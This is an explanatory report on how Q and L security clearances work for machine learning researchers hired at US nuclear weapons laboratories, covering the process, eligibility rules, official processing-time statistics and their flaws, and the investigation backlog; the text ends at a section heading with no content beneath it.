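# Security clearance delays and the hiring of machine learning researchers at US nuclear weapons laboratories

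## What Q and L clearances are and how a laboratory hire obtains one

Three laboratories design and maintain US nuclear weapons: Los Alamos in New Mexico, Lawrence Livermore in California, and Sandia, which has its main site in New Mexico and a smaller one in California. All three hire machine learning researchers. Many of their jobs require a security clearance, an official finding that a person is eligible to see classified information. A new hire usually waits months for one, while technology companies competing for the same people seldom have a comparable step. How much the wait hurts the laboratories depends first on which work needs a clearance, who can get one, and who controls the process.

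The federal government owns the laboratories, but contractors run them and employ almost everyone who works there. Triad National Security runs Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore National Security runs Livermore, and National Technology and Engineering Solutions of Sandia, a Honeywell subsidiary, runs Sandia. All three work for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons. The contractor hires a researcher and requests her clearance, and the government decides whether to grant it.

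### Why the Department of Energy has its own clearances

Officials classify ordinary government secrets under an executive order, on the president's authority. They mark a document Confidential, Secret or Top Secret if they judge that leaking it would damage national security. Nuclear weapons secrets fall under a statute, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which defines a separate category called Restricted Data. The category covers information on the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. Such information is Restricted Data from the moment it exists, whoever produced it and whether or not anyone has marked it, until the government removes it from the category.

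Congress also called for an investigation of people who would see Restricted Data, and it left the decision to the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency that then built the weapons. The Department of Energy inherited that job, along with two clearances of its own, called Q and L. They are formally "access authorizations", but the department calls them clearances in its rules for contractors, as does nearly everyone else. The current rules are in the department's *Personnel Security* (2022), an internal directive better known as Order 472.2A.

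| Clearance | Background investigation | Restricted Data | Other classified information | Special nuclear material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q | Tier 5 | All levels | Up to Top Secret | All categories, including Category I, the most sensitive |
| L | Tier 3 | Confidential only | Up to Secret | Categories II and III, in most cases |
| Top Secret | Tier 5 | Not by itself | Up to Top Secret | Not by itself |
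| Secret | Tier 3 | Not by itself | Up to Secret | Not by itself |

National standards require the same background investigation, Tier 5, for a Q and a Top Secret clearance, and a lighter one, Tier 3, for an L and a Secret clearance. People therefore often call a Q the nuclear version of Top Secret and an L the nuclear version of Secret. The comparison is fairly accurate for the investigations but less so for what the holder may read. Someone who arrives from the Pentagon with a Top Secret clearance still needs the department's approval for a Q. An L holder may read ordinary Secret documents but not Secret Restricted Data, which includes much weapon design information, so work on weapon design generally requires a Q.

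A clearance makes a person eligible for access to classified information but does not itself grant access. Whoever holds a classified document must also judge that the person asking for it has a need-to-know, meaning that she requires it for a task essential to an official government programme. She must also have signed a nondisclosure agreement. The Department of Energy gives nobody access because of office, position or clearance alone, so a Q holder in a computing group cannot read weapon designs unless her work requires them. Some information needs further approval. NNSA has its own procedures for the categories of nuclear weapon data known as Sigmas, and the department's senior intelligence officer approves access to Sensitive Compartmented Information, which covers intelligence sources and methods. A researcher who tests AI models against intelligence material could have a Q clearance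 and still be waiting for permission to start.

### From conditional offer to final decision

Suppose Livermore makes an offer to a machine learning researcher named Ruth, a US citizen who has just finished a doctorate and has never held a clearance. She would train models on the output of weapon simulations, some of it Secret Restricted Data, so she needs a Q clearance. Her offer is conditional on passing the laboratory's own checks. Officials divide the clearance process that follows into three phases: initiation, in which the laboratory and the department assemble a complete application; investigation, in which an outside agency checks her background; and adjudication, in which the department decides whether to grant the clearance.

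Ruth cannot start the process herself, because only an employer with a reason can request a clearance. Livermore must conclude that a Q is essential for the tasks in its contract and then explain why in writing. The explanation must cover her duties, the kinds and levels of classified information she would see, how often she would need it and for which projects. The Department of Energy rejects boilerplate, such as a statement that the job requires a clearance or that company policy is to clear all staff. Its example of a good justification describes a computer system engineer who needs the plans of a particular tritium facility, which are classified Secret.

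A laboratory cannot clear a group of promising graduates in advance and draw on them as posts open up, because the department forbids requests meant to create a pool of cleared employees or to prepare for classified work that nobody has yet specified. It also cannot request a clearance for Ruth from the department and from another agency at the same time. On paper, it cannot prefer a rival candidate because he already has a Q, since contractors must not make clearance status a determining factor in hiring. The federal manager of a site can require a clearance for someone with no classified duties if she might come across classified information by accident where she works and the site has no other reasonable way to prevent it. That could include a researcher whose own project is entirely open, though other posts need no clearance.

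Next the laboratory does its own check on Ruth. According to *Defense Nuclear Security*, a Department of Energy web page for people seeking clearances at NNSA sites, contractors must review the background of any uncleared applicant who will need a clearance and test her for illegal drugs. The review includes her degrees, recent employers and credit. The drug test must be negative and no more than 90 days old when she signs her security questionnaire, so if she delays signing, she may have to take the test again. The web page still gives the 60-day limit from an older version of the order. Cannabis counts as an illegal drug here, even though adults can legally buy it in California and New Mexico. The Bond Amendment, a federal statute, bars the department from clearing a current user of illegal drugs. Officials weigh past use along with the rest of her record.

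Ruth also gives fingerprints, which NNSA wants in electronic form before it opens the questionnaire to her. The questionnaire, Standard Form 86, covers where she has lived, worked and studied, any arrests, her foreign contacts, her finances, and her use of drugs and alcohol. According to Sandia's *DOE Clearance Topics of Interest*, applicants now fill it in through an online system called eApp. Ruth controls this part of initiation, and the form can come back to her if she omits an address or leaves an answer unexplained.

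Livermore then checks that the form is complete. Only employees it has designated and trained for this review may read the form, and it must tell Ruth in writing that it will use her answers for nothing else. The application then goes to NNSA's Office of Personnel and Facility Clearances and Classification, which handles clearances for the weapons laboratories. That office checks it again and returns it if it finds a problem. Otherwise, a federal employee there approves it for investigation. The laboratory doesn't pay the department for processing the case unless its contract requires it to.

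The case then goes to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), a Pentagon agency that carries out most federal background investigations. Neither Livermore nor the Department of Energy runs it. DCSA agents and contractors search employment, credit and criminal records. For a Tier 5 investigation they also interview Ruth and people who know her, such as neighbours and colleagues. The Federal Bureau of Investigation handles the investigation instead for a few posts, including those with access to special access programmes, which are secret programmes under tighter controls than usual.

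During the investigation, the laboratory can do little except make Ruth and her colleagues available for interviews. Ruth can help by answering investigators promptly, and Sandia warns applicants not to mistake their texts and emails for phishing. The Department of Energy lists foreign residence and foreign employment as causes of delay, so a postdoctoral year in Zurich could lengthen the investigation. Ruth can follow her case in an online tracking system, which shows when DCSA has scheduled the investigation, when the department has received the finished report, and when it has made a decision.

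The Department of Energy alone decides whether to grant the clearance. DCSA supplies a report, but neither it nor the laboratory has a vote. Contractor staff may help prepare the determination, but only federal employees with the right training may make it. They apply government-wide guidelines on matters such as foreign influence, money, drugs, criminal conduct and honesty. If the department has no information that raises a concern under these guidelines, it must grant the clearance. If it does have such information, officials try to resolve the concern. They can send the applicant written questions, conduct an interview, ask for a financial statement, require a mental health evaluation or consult counterintelligence staff. If they resolve the concern, they must grant the clearance.

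If they are not satisfied, the case goes to administrative review under Part 710 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the department's procedure for disputed clearances. Ruth receives a letter that sets out each concern, and she has 20 days to ask for a hearing before an administrative judge. She may bring a lawyer at her own expense, and she must show why she should have the clearance. Either side can appeal the judge's decision to a panel. She can also skip the hearing and let the director of the NNSA clearance office make the first decision. If she loses, she can ask for reconsideration after 12 months, provided she again has a genuine job offer that requires a clearance. The Department of Energy (2024) amended Part 710 in July 2024, the first substantive update since 2016, to cover people in "sensitive" positions as well as those who need classified information, and to add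 appeal rights for people who allege retaliation. Ruth's route is much the same as before.

The department tells Livermore the outcome but not the reasons for it, because it does not release personnel security files to contractors other than those who work on the clearance programme. Until the laboratory receives that notification, it must keep Ruth away from classified information unless the department grants her interim access, which it does only in exceptional circumstances. If she is denied a clearance, the laboratory does not have to dismiss her and may move her to work that doesn't require one.

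Someone who already holds a suitable clearance at another agency avoids most of this process. Under a policy called reciprocity, the department accepts other agencies' investigations and decisions unless there is new adverse information or another listed exception applies. A former Q holder can regain the clearance without a new investigation if less than 24 months have passed since it ended, the old investigation is under seven years old and nothing of concern has come up since. A new graduate like Ruth can't use either route.

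### Citizenship

Only US citizens aged 18 or over can hold a Q or L clearance, and the laboratory must see proof of citizenship before it submits the request. People born in the country can show a passport or a certified birth certificate. Naturalised citizens are equally eligible and show a certificate of naturalisation. Dual citizens may also apply. The Department of Energy tells its adjudicators to note a second citizenship but does not regard it alone as a sign of a counterintelligence problem. Sandia cautions that dual citizenship may count against someone who later needs access to Sigma data or Sensitive Compartmented Information.

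As an exception, the department can grant a non-citizen a Limited Access Authorization if the person has unusual expertise that a specific mission urgently needs and no qualified citizen is available. The investigation must be as thorough as one for Top Secret. The contractor's most senior cleared manager and the head of the relevant headquarters programme must approve the request before the director of personnel security makes the final decision. Holders may see only information that the government is willing to release to their own country. They may never see Top Secret information or Restricted Data, which makes the authorization nearly useless for weapons work. (Foreigners who already hold a clearance from their own government follow a different path, through an assurance from that government.) Jobs that require a Q clearance are therefore closed to machine learning researchers without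 US citizenship, however fast the process becomes.

### Which order is in force

These rules, set out in Order 472.2A from 2022, still apply, although the Department of Energy's website lists the order as archived. Despite a title that sounds like a replacement, the department's *Safeguards and Security Program* (Order 470.7, August 2026) did not cancel 472.2A. It cancelled eight other orders on subjects such as physical protection, information security and the control of nuclear material, and its short passage on vetting refers readers to the current version of 472.2A for the rules on eligibility.

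The archived document appears to be the original text of the Department of Energy's *Personnel Security* (2022). The department replaced it on 28 October 2024 with an amended version, Change 1, which is now in force. Change 1 keeps the 2022 definitions of Q and L and the basic citizenship rule word for word. One difference is that it sets out the standards for identity badges in an appendix, whereas the 2022 text referred to a separate order.

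Contract records support this. Fermilab's *FFDG Prime Contract Appendix I Section J9* lists the orders that bind the contractor at the physics laboratory in Illinois. It shows Order 470.7 as an addition dated 18 August 2026 and several of the orders that 470.7 cancelled as removed, but it still includes Order 472.2A Change 1. Fermilab is not a weapons laboratory, but it works under the same departmental directives. The new order was part of a wider overhaul in which the department revised or cancelled about 58 directives, according to Berkeley Lab's *Modernizing DOE Operating Directives Initiative* (2026). Berkeley Lab calls that batch Phase I, so a later phase may still change the clearance rules.

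Almost nothing changed for Ruth in August 2026. She fills in the same questionnaire and takes the same drug test, and the same officials decide on her clearance. Under Order 470.7, each laboratory develops its own badge programme according to local risk, subject to federal approval, so the places open to uncleared staff could differ more from one laboratory to the next. Any such change will take time, because a contractor's old security requirements stay in force until the government formally changes its contract.

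## How long Q and L clearances take, according to official timing records

In the last three months of 2025, new Q cases for Department of Energy contractors took an average of 141 days from application to decision, and new L cases took 93. Those averages exclude the slowest tenth of cases and any time before the applicant submits her security questionnaire. Ruth, the graduate whom Livermore wants to hire, should plan for closer to five or six months.

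The numbers come from the March 2026 meeting of the National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee, a public forum where officials and contractors' representatives discuss security rules. NISPPAC (2026) published the Department of Energy's slides with the meeting's minutes. In the transcript, also published by NISPPAC (2026), Jaime Gordon of the department's Office of Security reads out the averages for each phase. DCSA supplies the data and sorts cases by type of investigation, so Q cases appear on the slides as Top Secret and L cases as Secret.

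The slides cover contractors across the department and do not separate out the weapons laboratories. Most of the cases are for Q clearances. During 2025 the department decided 9,265 new Top Secret cases for contractors and 2,093 new Secret ones.

### The Department of Energy's times since 2017

| Period | Clearance | Initiation | Investigation | Adjudication | Total (average days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
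| October–December 2017 | Top Secret (Q) | 17 | 344 | 24 | 385 |
| April–June 2022 | Top Secret (Q) | – | – | – | 105 |
| October 2023–September 2024, range of quarters | Top Secret (Q) | – | – | – | 144–174 |
| October–December 2025 | Top Secret (Q) | 4 | 108 | 29 | 141 |
| October–December 2017 | Secret (L) | 11 | 149 | 17 | 177 |
| October–December 2025 | Secret (L) | 6 | 71 | 16 | 93 |

The oldest figures are from ClearanceJobs (2018), the news site of a job board for people with clearances. The site labelled them "Q1 2018" and published them in mid-March, so they must refer to the first quarter of the federal fiscal year, which begins in October. The 2022 total is from the site's *Department of Energy Clearance Processing Times Head in the Right Direction* (2022). The range for fiscal 2024 is from a later ClearanceJobs article, which described times that year as stable, although clearances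 took 30 days longer in the slowest quarter than in the fastest.

Q applicants in late 2017 waited more than a year on average. By late 2025 the average wait had fallen by 244 days, and faster investigations accounted for 236 of them. Adjudication, the department's own part of the work, took 24 days in the earlier quarter and 29 in the later one. The wait for L clearances fell by 84 days, 78 of them because of faster investigations. The department therefore had little to do with the improvement, and it could do little to stop waits from growing again if investigations slowed.

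The decline was uneven. Q cases fell to 105 days in 2022, after a year in which the average dropped by 21 days for Top Secret and 31 days for Secret. Processing then slowed again, so anyone who accepted a job offer in 2024 relying on the 2022 figure would have expected to wait three and a half months and probably waited five or more.

Some alarming numbers in the same records are for reinvestigations of people who already held a clearance, not for new hires. In late 2017, reinvestigations for Top Secret clearances averaged 551 days. Gordon told the March 2026 meeting that the longest cases of the previous quarter took 387 days, but on the slides that number is the December average for Top Secret reinvestigations, of which the department decided only 14 that month. The department no longer reinvestigates people on a fixed schedule, but does so when continuous vetting (an automated check of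 records) or an employee's own report raises a concern that officials cannot otherwise resolve. Such cases are unusual and difficult.

In the slides, monthly averages for new Q cases in 2025 peaked at 187 days, almost certainly in October. Gordon's figures were about 142 days for November and about 114 for December, and the department decided 739 cases in October, 679 in November and 1,323 in December. Since the whole quarter averaged 141 days, October's average must have been close to 187. The same arithmetic gives roughly 55 days of adjudication in October, compared with 26 in November and 16 in December, so slow decisions at the department probably contributed a good deal to the peak. This is a reconstruction, because Gordon read some of the monthly figures under the wrong heading. L cases varied less, averaging about 110 days in their slowest month.

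The department decided more Q cases in December than in any other month of the year, and nearly twice as many as in November, although Gordon suggested that December was faster because there were fewer cases. An office can lower its average by closing many recent, simple cases without speeding up slow ones. It is unclear whether that happened in December, but the month supplied almost half of the quarter's decisions, so the figure of 141 days may make the process look slightly faster than it was.

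The table does not include any later quarters. ISOO (2026), the National Archives office that chairs the committee, scheduled the next public meeting for 2 September 2026. ClearanceJobs' account of the latest meeting gave new figures for defence contractors but none for the Department of Energy.

### Why the defence contractors' figure does not fit a Q applicant

Candidates are most likely to find those defence figures, which show much longer waits. New Top Secret cases for defence contractors took an average of 243 days, and Secret cases took 197.

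| Cases | Which cases count | Initiation | Investigation | Adjudication | Total (average days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Top Secret (Q), October–December 2025 | Fastest 90 percent | 4 | 108 | 29 | 141 |
| Defence Top Secret, October–December 2025 | Fastest 90 percent | 19 | 140 | 68 | 227 |
| Defence Top Secret, reported September 2026 | All | 20 | 97 | 126 | 243 |
| Energy Secret (L), October–December 2025 | Fastest 90 percent | 6 | 71 | 16 | 93 |
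| Defence Secret, October–December 2025 | Fastest 90 percent | 19 | 71 | 66 | 156 |
| Defence Secret, reported September 2026 | All | 21 | 59 | 117 | 197 |

Adjudication took 126 of the 243 days. For defence contractors, DCSA conducts the investigation, and another part of the agency makes the decision. DCSA told the March meeting that thousands of finished investigations were waiting for its adjudicators. The Department of Energy would decide Ruth's case, and its adjudicators have a separate queue.

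The two sets of figures can be compared fairly for the last quarter of 2025, when both used the same method. Defence contractors waited 86 days longer than Department of Energy contractors for a Top Secret decision: 15 days more in initiation, 32 in investigation and 39 in adjudication. For Secret cases, investigations averaged 71 days for both groups, but defence contractors still waited 63 days longer overall, with 13 of those days in initiation and 50 in adjudication. Waits therefore differed greatly depending on who made the decision, even though the same agency did the same kind of investigation for both groups.

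It is less clear why DCSA finished Tier 5 investigations faster for the Department of Energy than for defence contractors. The two groups of applicants may differ in ways that affect how long an investigation takes, such as how many have lived abroad or held a clearance before. If so, the investigation of a machine learning researcher with a foreign postdoc might take closer to the defence figure, though adjudication still would not.

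ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) reported the 227-day defence average in March and noted that it was above official benchmarks. The September average was 16 days higher, at 243 days, but it includes the slowest tenth of cases, which the March average left out. The increase therefore does not show that defence cases slowed. If nothing else had changed, a slowest tenth averaging about 390 days would account for the whole difference.

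The individual phases did change, however. Average investigation time fell from 140 days to 97 even though the later figure includes the slowest cases, so investigations must have become faster. Adjudication time nearly doubled. If including the slowest cases were the only cause, the slowest tenth would have spent about 650 days each in adjudication, far more than the 390 days that would explain their entire wait, so most of the rise must be real. This is mildly encouraging for Q applicants, who share the investigation phase but not the adjudication phase. Their investigations could well take less than the 108 days recorded in late 2025, though the Department of Energy's figures do not yet confirm it.

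### What auditors found wrong with the averages

In December 2025 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, cast doubt on nearly all official clearance times from the previous five years. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) examined the data that agencies send to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees clearances across government. That office has required quarterly reports since 2019 and uses them to judge whether agencies meet their targets.

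The auditors chose seven agencies: DCSA (which reports for the Pentagon), the Department of Energy, the Treasury, the General Services Administration, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the US Agency for International Development and the National Capital Planning Commission. They compared the agencies' figures for April to June 2024 with their own calculations from individual case records. Of 305 statistics, 118 were inaccurate and the agencies had failed to supply another 73.

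GAO checked 42 timeliness statistics and found 36 of them inaccurate, by between 1 and 63 percent. A single mistake in DCSA's method caused 30 of the 36 errors, and nearly half of those 30 statistics were off by at least 20 percent. The other six were off by less than 20 percent.

DCSA's mistake affected several agencies, including the Department of Energy. GAO checked 12 timeliness statistics for the Pentagon and six each for Energy, the Treasury and the General Services Administration. GAO does not list the errors by agency, but all 30 of these statistics were inaccurate, so all six for Energy were too. How far off they were is unknown.

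Some of the department's other data were also unreliable. It reported 28 completed Secret reinvestigations of government employees, but its own case records contained 53. GAO also found that the department had reported different numbers of clearance holders in two fields that should have matched. These errors do not affect the waiting times, but they are a reason to doubt that the department's figures are exact.

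GAO chose the seven agencies in its audit for variety, so the error rates it found do not represent the whole government. GAO could check a published average against the case records, but could not check whether the records themselves were accurate.

### How trimming each phase lowers the average

DCSA left out the wrong cases when it calculated the average time for each phase. The official rule was to rank a quarter's cases by total time, drop the slowest tenth, and calculate every average from the rest. DCSA followed this rule for the total, but for each phase it ranked the cases again by the time spent in that phase and dropped the slowest tenth. The averages for the total and the three phases therefore came from four different sets of cases.

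Ten invented cases show the effect.

| Case | Initiation | Investigation | Adjudication | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 62 | 8 | 72 |
| 2 | 3 | 70 | 12 | 85 |
| 3 | 3 | 75 | 13 | 91 |
| 4 | 4 | 80 | 15 | 99 |
| 5 | 4 | 90 | 17 | 111 |
| 6 | 5 | 95 | 20 | 120 |
| 7 | 5 | 105 | 20 | 130 |
| 8 | 32 | 100 | 20 | 152 |
| 9 | 5 | 115 | 100 | 220 |
| 10 | 5 | 287 | 28 | 320 |
| **Average of all ten** | 6.8 | 107.9 | 25.3 | 140 |
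| **Average without case 10 (official rule)** | 7 | 88 | 25 | 120 |
| **Slowest dropped in each phase (DCSA)** | 4 | 88 | 17 | 109 |

The official rule excludes case 10, which took longest overall, and the other nine cases average 120 days. DCSA's method excludes the slowest case in each phase: case 8 from initiation, where its paperwork took 32 days, case 10 from investigation, and case 9 from adjudication, where the decision took 100 days. The three phase averages then add up to 109 days. That total describes an applicant who meets no delay at any stage, although two of the nine people in the official sample, cases 8 and 9, did meet one.

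The error can only make reported times too short. Removing the slowest of the ten cases in a phase gives the lowest average that any nine of them could produce for that phase. Each phase average is therefore either correct or too low, and so is their sum. GAO found that the error made initiation at the General Services Administration appear to take 28 days when it took 36. In another case, the error made the Pentagon appear to have met a target for contractors that it had missed.

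In this example, DCSA's end-to-end average would still have been 120, because the agency trimmed it correctly. Readers who rely on the phase averages or add them together will get wrong figures. The Department of Energy's March 2026 slides show each average as a stack of its three phases. If the published totals for fiscal 2024 came from a similar chart, they were sums of phases and were probably too low.

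### Whether the correction explains the rise

DCSA officials told GAO that their agency had used the wrong method since fiscal 2020 and had corrected it starting in the first quarter of fiscal 2025, which began in October 2024. If the correction raised published averages, Energy's cases could appear to have slowed even if they had not.

Q cases did slow down between 2022 and fiscal 2024. The error in DCSA's old method cannot easily explain the main rise in the table, from 105 days in 2022 to between 144 and 174 in fiscal 2024, because DCSA used that method throughout. The size of the error may have varied from quarter to quarter, but to produce the rise by itself, it would have had to remove more than a quarter of the true figure in 2022 and almost nothing in 2024.

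The 2025 peak of 187 days came after the correction, so the new method may account for some or all of the apparent rise from 2024. If the fiscal 2024 totals were 10 percent too low, the true range would have been 160 to 193 days, which includes 187. If they were 20 percent too low, the range would have been 180 to 218 days, and the 2025 peak would look fairly ordinary. The new method probably did not cause a dramatic jump in adjudication times, though. ClearanceJobs' *Department of Energy Shares FY25 Q2 Security Clearance Processing Metrics* (2025) described modest gains in the department's adjudication speed during the first half of fiscal 2025, just after the change.

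The correction also makes the most recent average, 141 days, look better, because it is lower under the stricter method than the average for any quarter of fiscal 2024 under the lenient one. If the old totals were sums of phases, Q cases sped up by more than the published numbers show. The 2017 figures predate the mistake, so it does not affect the long fall from 385 days.

### Counting every case

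Even a correct average of the fastest 90 percent is a poor guide for applicants, who cannot choose to be in that group. The older averages also leave out the slowest tenth, whom employers hire and wait for. Perry Russell-Hunter, who directs the Pentagon's office for contested clearances, told the March 2026 meeting that 98 percent of applications and reinvestigations end favourably. If that also holds for new applicants, at least four out of five people in the slowest tenth eventually receive their clearance.

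Under guidance that the intelligence director and the Office of Personnel Management issued in 2023, agencies must meet their time targets on average across all cases from fiscal 2026, rather than across the fastest 90 percent. In March 2026, both DCSA and the Department of Energy were still presenting averages of the fastest 90 percent for the first quarter of that fiscal year. DCSA had switched to all cases by the September report. The Performance Accountability Council, the interagency council in charge of clearance reform, has also moved end-to-end times out of the main part of its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) and into a supplement of "legacy metrics".

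Averaging all cases avoids having to decide which ones to drop, but the result can't be compared directly with earlier averages. The Department of Energy's first such average will probably be higher than 141 even if nothing has slowed down.

The overall average can be roughly estimated in advance, because it equals nine-tenths of the average for the faster group plus one-tenth of the average for the slowest group. The faster group averaged 141 days, so the overall average would be 157 days if the slowest tenth averaged 300 days, and 167 if it averaged 400. The department's slides do not show how long the slowest cases take, so the 300 and 400 days are assumptions. Under them, people in the slowest group would wait an average of 159 or 259 days longer than those in the faster group, but each extra 100 days in the slowest group's average adds only ten days to the overall average.

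The official statistics left out the time applicants spend filling in and correcting the questionnaire, because officials defined initiation as beginning when the applicant submits it and ending when her agency sends it to the investigators. Officials at five of the seven agencies told GAO that people usually take 3 to 10 days to fill in the form and another 2 to 5 days to correct it if it comes back, for a total of up to 15 days. How often forms come back varies widely. DCSA said it finds errors in 5 percent of applications, while the Agency for International Development put its own rate at 50 percent.

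The reform includes a new measure of initiation, due in fiscal 2026, that covers this missing time. The Department of Energy's figures for late 2025 do not yet appear to use it. Gordon confirmed at the March meeting that initiation starts after the applicant's form has gone through the online system. The four-day average for initiating a Q case is therefore a poor guide to how long Ruth will spend tracking down old addresses and the names of foreign colleagues. In the defence figures, initiation for Top Secret cases rose only from 19 days to 20 between the March and September reports, so the wider definition had no obvious effect there either.

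With 15 days added for the form, the estimate for a Q clearance is 172 to 182 days, or just under six months. With the same 15 days added to the older average, an L clearance would take about three and a half months, or somewhat longer if the slowest cases are included. Neither estimate includes the laboratory's own background check, the drug test or the written justification for the clearance, which all come earlier. A preliminary determination may let Ruth start on unclassified tasks much sooner than her clearance would arrive.

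However the averages are calculated, they leave out candidates who withdraw before a decision, because the statistics cover only cases decided during the quarter. If a candidate gives up in the fourth month and joins a technology company, her wait does not count.

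## Why investigations back up: case counts from the 1980s to 2026

Investigation took 108 of the 141 days in the average Q case at the end of 2025. For much of that time, the file waits for records offices to reply or for an agent to be free, so Ruth's wait depends heavily on how many other files DCSA has open when hers arrives. *Personnel Vetting*, a GAO director's testimony to Congress, reports that DCSA carries out 95 percent of the government's background investigations (Czyz, 2026). Most of the people ahead of Ruth are being investigated for jobs unrelated to nuclear weapons.

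### How a queue becomes a wait

A simple relation, known to queueing theorists as Little's law, links the size of a queue to the time people spend in it:

Average wait in days = open cases ÷ cases finished per day

Overbaugh (2026), then acting director of DCSA, gave the agency's case counts to a House committee in *Statement by Deputy Under Secretary of War for Intelligence and Security*. In fiscal 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025), DCSA conducted 426,400 Secret-level investigations, 142,800 Top Secret-level investigations and 423,300 suitability investigations, which test a person's fitness for a government job. That is a total of 992,500, or about 2,720 a day. The total excludes about 1.6 million quick criminal-history checks, which would make the wait look much too short. The inventory fell from just over 290,000 cases in September 2024 to about 100,000 in January 2026. At 2,720 cases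 a day, that is a drop from 107 days of work to 37.

The formula averages over very different cases, so neither number is a forecast for Ruth. Top Secret-level investigations made up one in seven of the total, but they take the longest. For April to June 2026, the formula gives about 44 days across all types of investigation. Counting every case, the Performance Accountability Council reported 82 days for high-risk investigations, which include Tier 5, and 57 for moderate-risk ones, which include Tier 3. Multiplying 82 days by about 390 high-risk cases a day gives about 32,000 open at once, roughly a quarter of the queue.

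The formula also does not account for the order in which applicants are processed. If a tenth of applicants are given priority and finish in 10 days when the overall average is 40, everyone else averages about 43 days. The formula covers only the investigation, so adjudication takes additional time.

A more serious problem is that the formula assumes a steady queue, and DCSA's has been far from steady. The table shows the council's quarterly count of open cases and the government-wide average time for a new Top Secret clearance. Those averages cover only the fastest 90 percent of cases and come from the reporting system in which GAO found widespread errors.

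| End of quarter | Open cases, quarterly series | Other official count | Average days, new Top Secret clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 259,000 | 291,200 | 183 |
| December 2024 | 244,000 | – | 199 |
| March 2025 | 215,000 | 222,700 (April) | 206 |
| June 2025 | 203,000 | – | 201 |
| September 2025 | 162,000 | – | 220 |
| December 2025 | 109,000 | 117,000 | 205 |
| March 2026 | 101,000 | – | 148 |
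| June 2026 | 121,000 | over 152,000 | – |

During fiscal 2025 the queue shrank by 97,000 cases, but the average clearance time rose from 183 days to 220 because a case enters the average only when it closes, and DCSA was closing old ones. The Performance Accountability Council explained this at the time and predicted that the averages would soon improve, which they did in early 2026. The average published in late 2025 therefore reflected the waits of people who had applied when the queue was near its peak.

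The same figures show that a small gap between cases received and cases completed can quickly change the size of the queue. If DCSA finished 992,500 cases while its inventory fell by 97,000, about 895,000 new ones must have arrived. The agency completed only 11 percent more cases than it received, yet it cut the queue by more than a third within a year. If it had instead completed 97,000 fewer cases than it received, the queue would have grown just as fast.

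### The Department of Energy's own backlog

In December 1985 the Department of Energy began requiring reinvestigation every five years for everyone with a clearance, not just certain employees with special access. The change immediately made 132,000 people overdue, according to GAO's *Nuclear Security* (1993). The department planned to reinvestigate about 26,000 of them a year but did not start until 1988, when the backlog had grown to about 135,000. Neither the department nor the Office of Personnel Management, which did most of the investigating, had enough staff. New hires also waited, and GAO confirmed delays of up to 35 months.

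From 1988 to 1992 the department processed about 48,000 cases a year, 27,000 of them reinvestigations and 21,000 new clearances. At that pace, a backlog of 135,000 cases would take 2.8 years, or about 34 months, to clear, which is close to the worst delays in the files. By June 1993 only 1,033 overdue cases remained, about eight days of work. Yet contractors estimated that a Q clearance took four to six months in 1992. The backlog figure counted overdue reinvestigations but not new applicants' open cases, so it could fall almost to zero without new applicants waiting any less.

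The department did this partly by adding staff. Some offices more than doubled their clearance staff, and the Office of Personnel Management hired many more investigators. The department also cut the number of clearances from about 220,000 in 1986 to 174,000 in 1992, in some cases just by deleting outdated entries from its database. The cut probably mattered a good deal, because 27,000 reinvestigations a year for five years would have covered only the backlog of 135,000, while other employees were reaching their own five-year mark. GAO's *Nuclear security*, an earlier audit of the same programme, had noted that the number and level of clearances largely determine the reinvestigation workload.

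Difficult cases stayed slow. Department officials told GAO that more than 60 percent of their cases contained unfavourable or questionable information that needed clearing up, such as debts, drug use or omissions on the form. In 20 long-running Q cases at the Albuquerque office, the department took an average of 21 months to grant clearance. The auditors partly blamed contractors who did too little pre-employment checking of the kind Livermore runs on Ruth, since a problem an employer misses in the first week may surface only after months of investigation.

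### From 725,000 cases to the 2024 rise

The government-wide queue peaked at 725,000 cases in April 2018. Clearing it would take almost nine months even at DCSA's 2025 pace. The Office of Personnel Management still ran most investigations, and it had lost much of its capacity in 2014 when it dropped its largest contractor, USIS. A senator recalled at a Senate Intelligence Committee (2024) hearing that a Top Secret clearance then took about two years on average.

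In March 2018 the government launched Trusted Workforce 2.0, a reform that aims to get people to work sooner, replace periodic reinvestigations with continuous automated checks, and put all vetting on modern computer systems. DCSA took over the investigations the following year, and the queue fell. At the 2024 hearing, the senator described the queue as a steady state of about 200,000 cases.

Part of the fall since 2018 comes from a change in what officials count. Since early 2022 the inventory has covered only initial investigations, while older totals also included reinvestigations and other types, according to the Performance Accountability Council. Those other types have since averaged 10 percent of all cases. Their share was probably larger in 2018, before continuous checks replaced most reinvestigations, but the change in counting can't plausibly explain the whole drop from 725,000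 to 200,000.

The queue grew from 246,000 cases in June 2024 to 259,000 in September. Tier 5 investigations took an average of 169 days that summer, against a goal of 80, according to Federal News Network's *DCSA ‘tiger team’ digs into growing background investigations backlog*.

The rise coincided with the breakdown of the reform's main computer project, the National Background Investigation Services. The Pentagon began the project in 2016, a year after the theft of vetting files on more than 22 million people from the Office of Personnel Management. It was supposed to handle the whole process, from the applicant's questionnaire to the final decision, and to be ready in 2019. DCSA inherited the project in 2020 and promised to deliver the initial capabilities by the end of fiscal 2023 and retire the old systems a year later. It missed those dates too, and paused development in early 2024.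 Czyz puts spending through fiscal 2024 at $2.4 billion, including about $1.3 billion to keep the old systems running.

The Pentagon is now modernising the old systems instead of building a new one. It expects to spend another $2.2 billion through fiscal 2031 and to finish development by the end of fiscal 2027. GAO considers the new cost estimate reliable but not the schedule, because the programme has not worked out which tasks would delay the finish date if they ran late, or analysed the risk of delay. Between April 2025 and January 2026, officials postponed at least 46 percent of the reform's milestones that depend on the system, and they have moved the end of the whole reform from fiscal 2026 to fiscal 2028.

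Staff presumably closed fewer cases because they were working in ageing systems whose replacements were late, which would have added to the 2024 backlog, but nobody has measured the effect. DCSA cut its queue by more than half in 2025 with the new system still unfinished, so it did not need to complete the failed project to shorten the queue.

### The fall in 2025 and the shutdown

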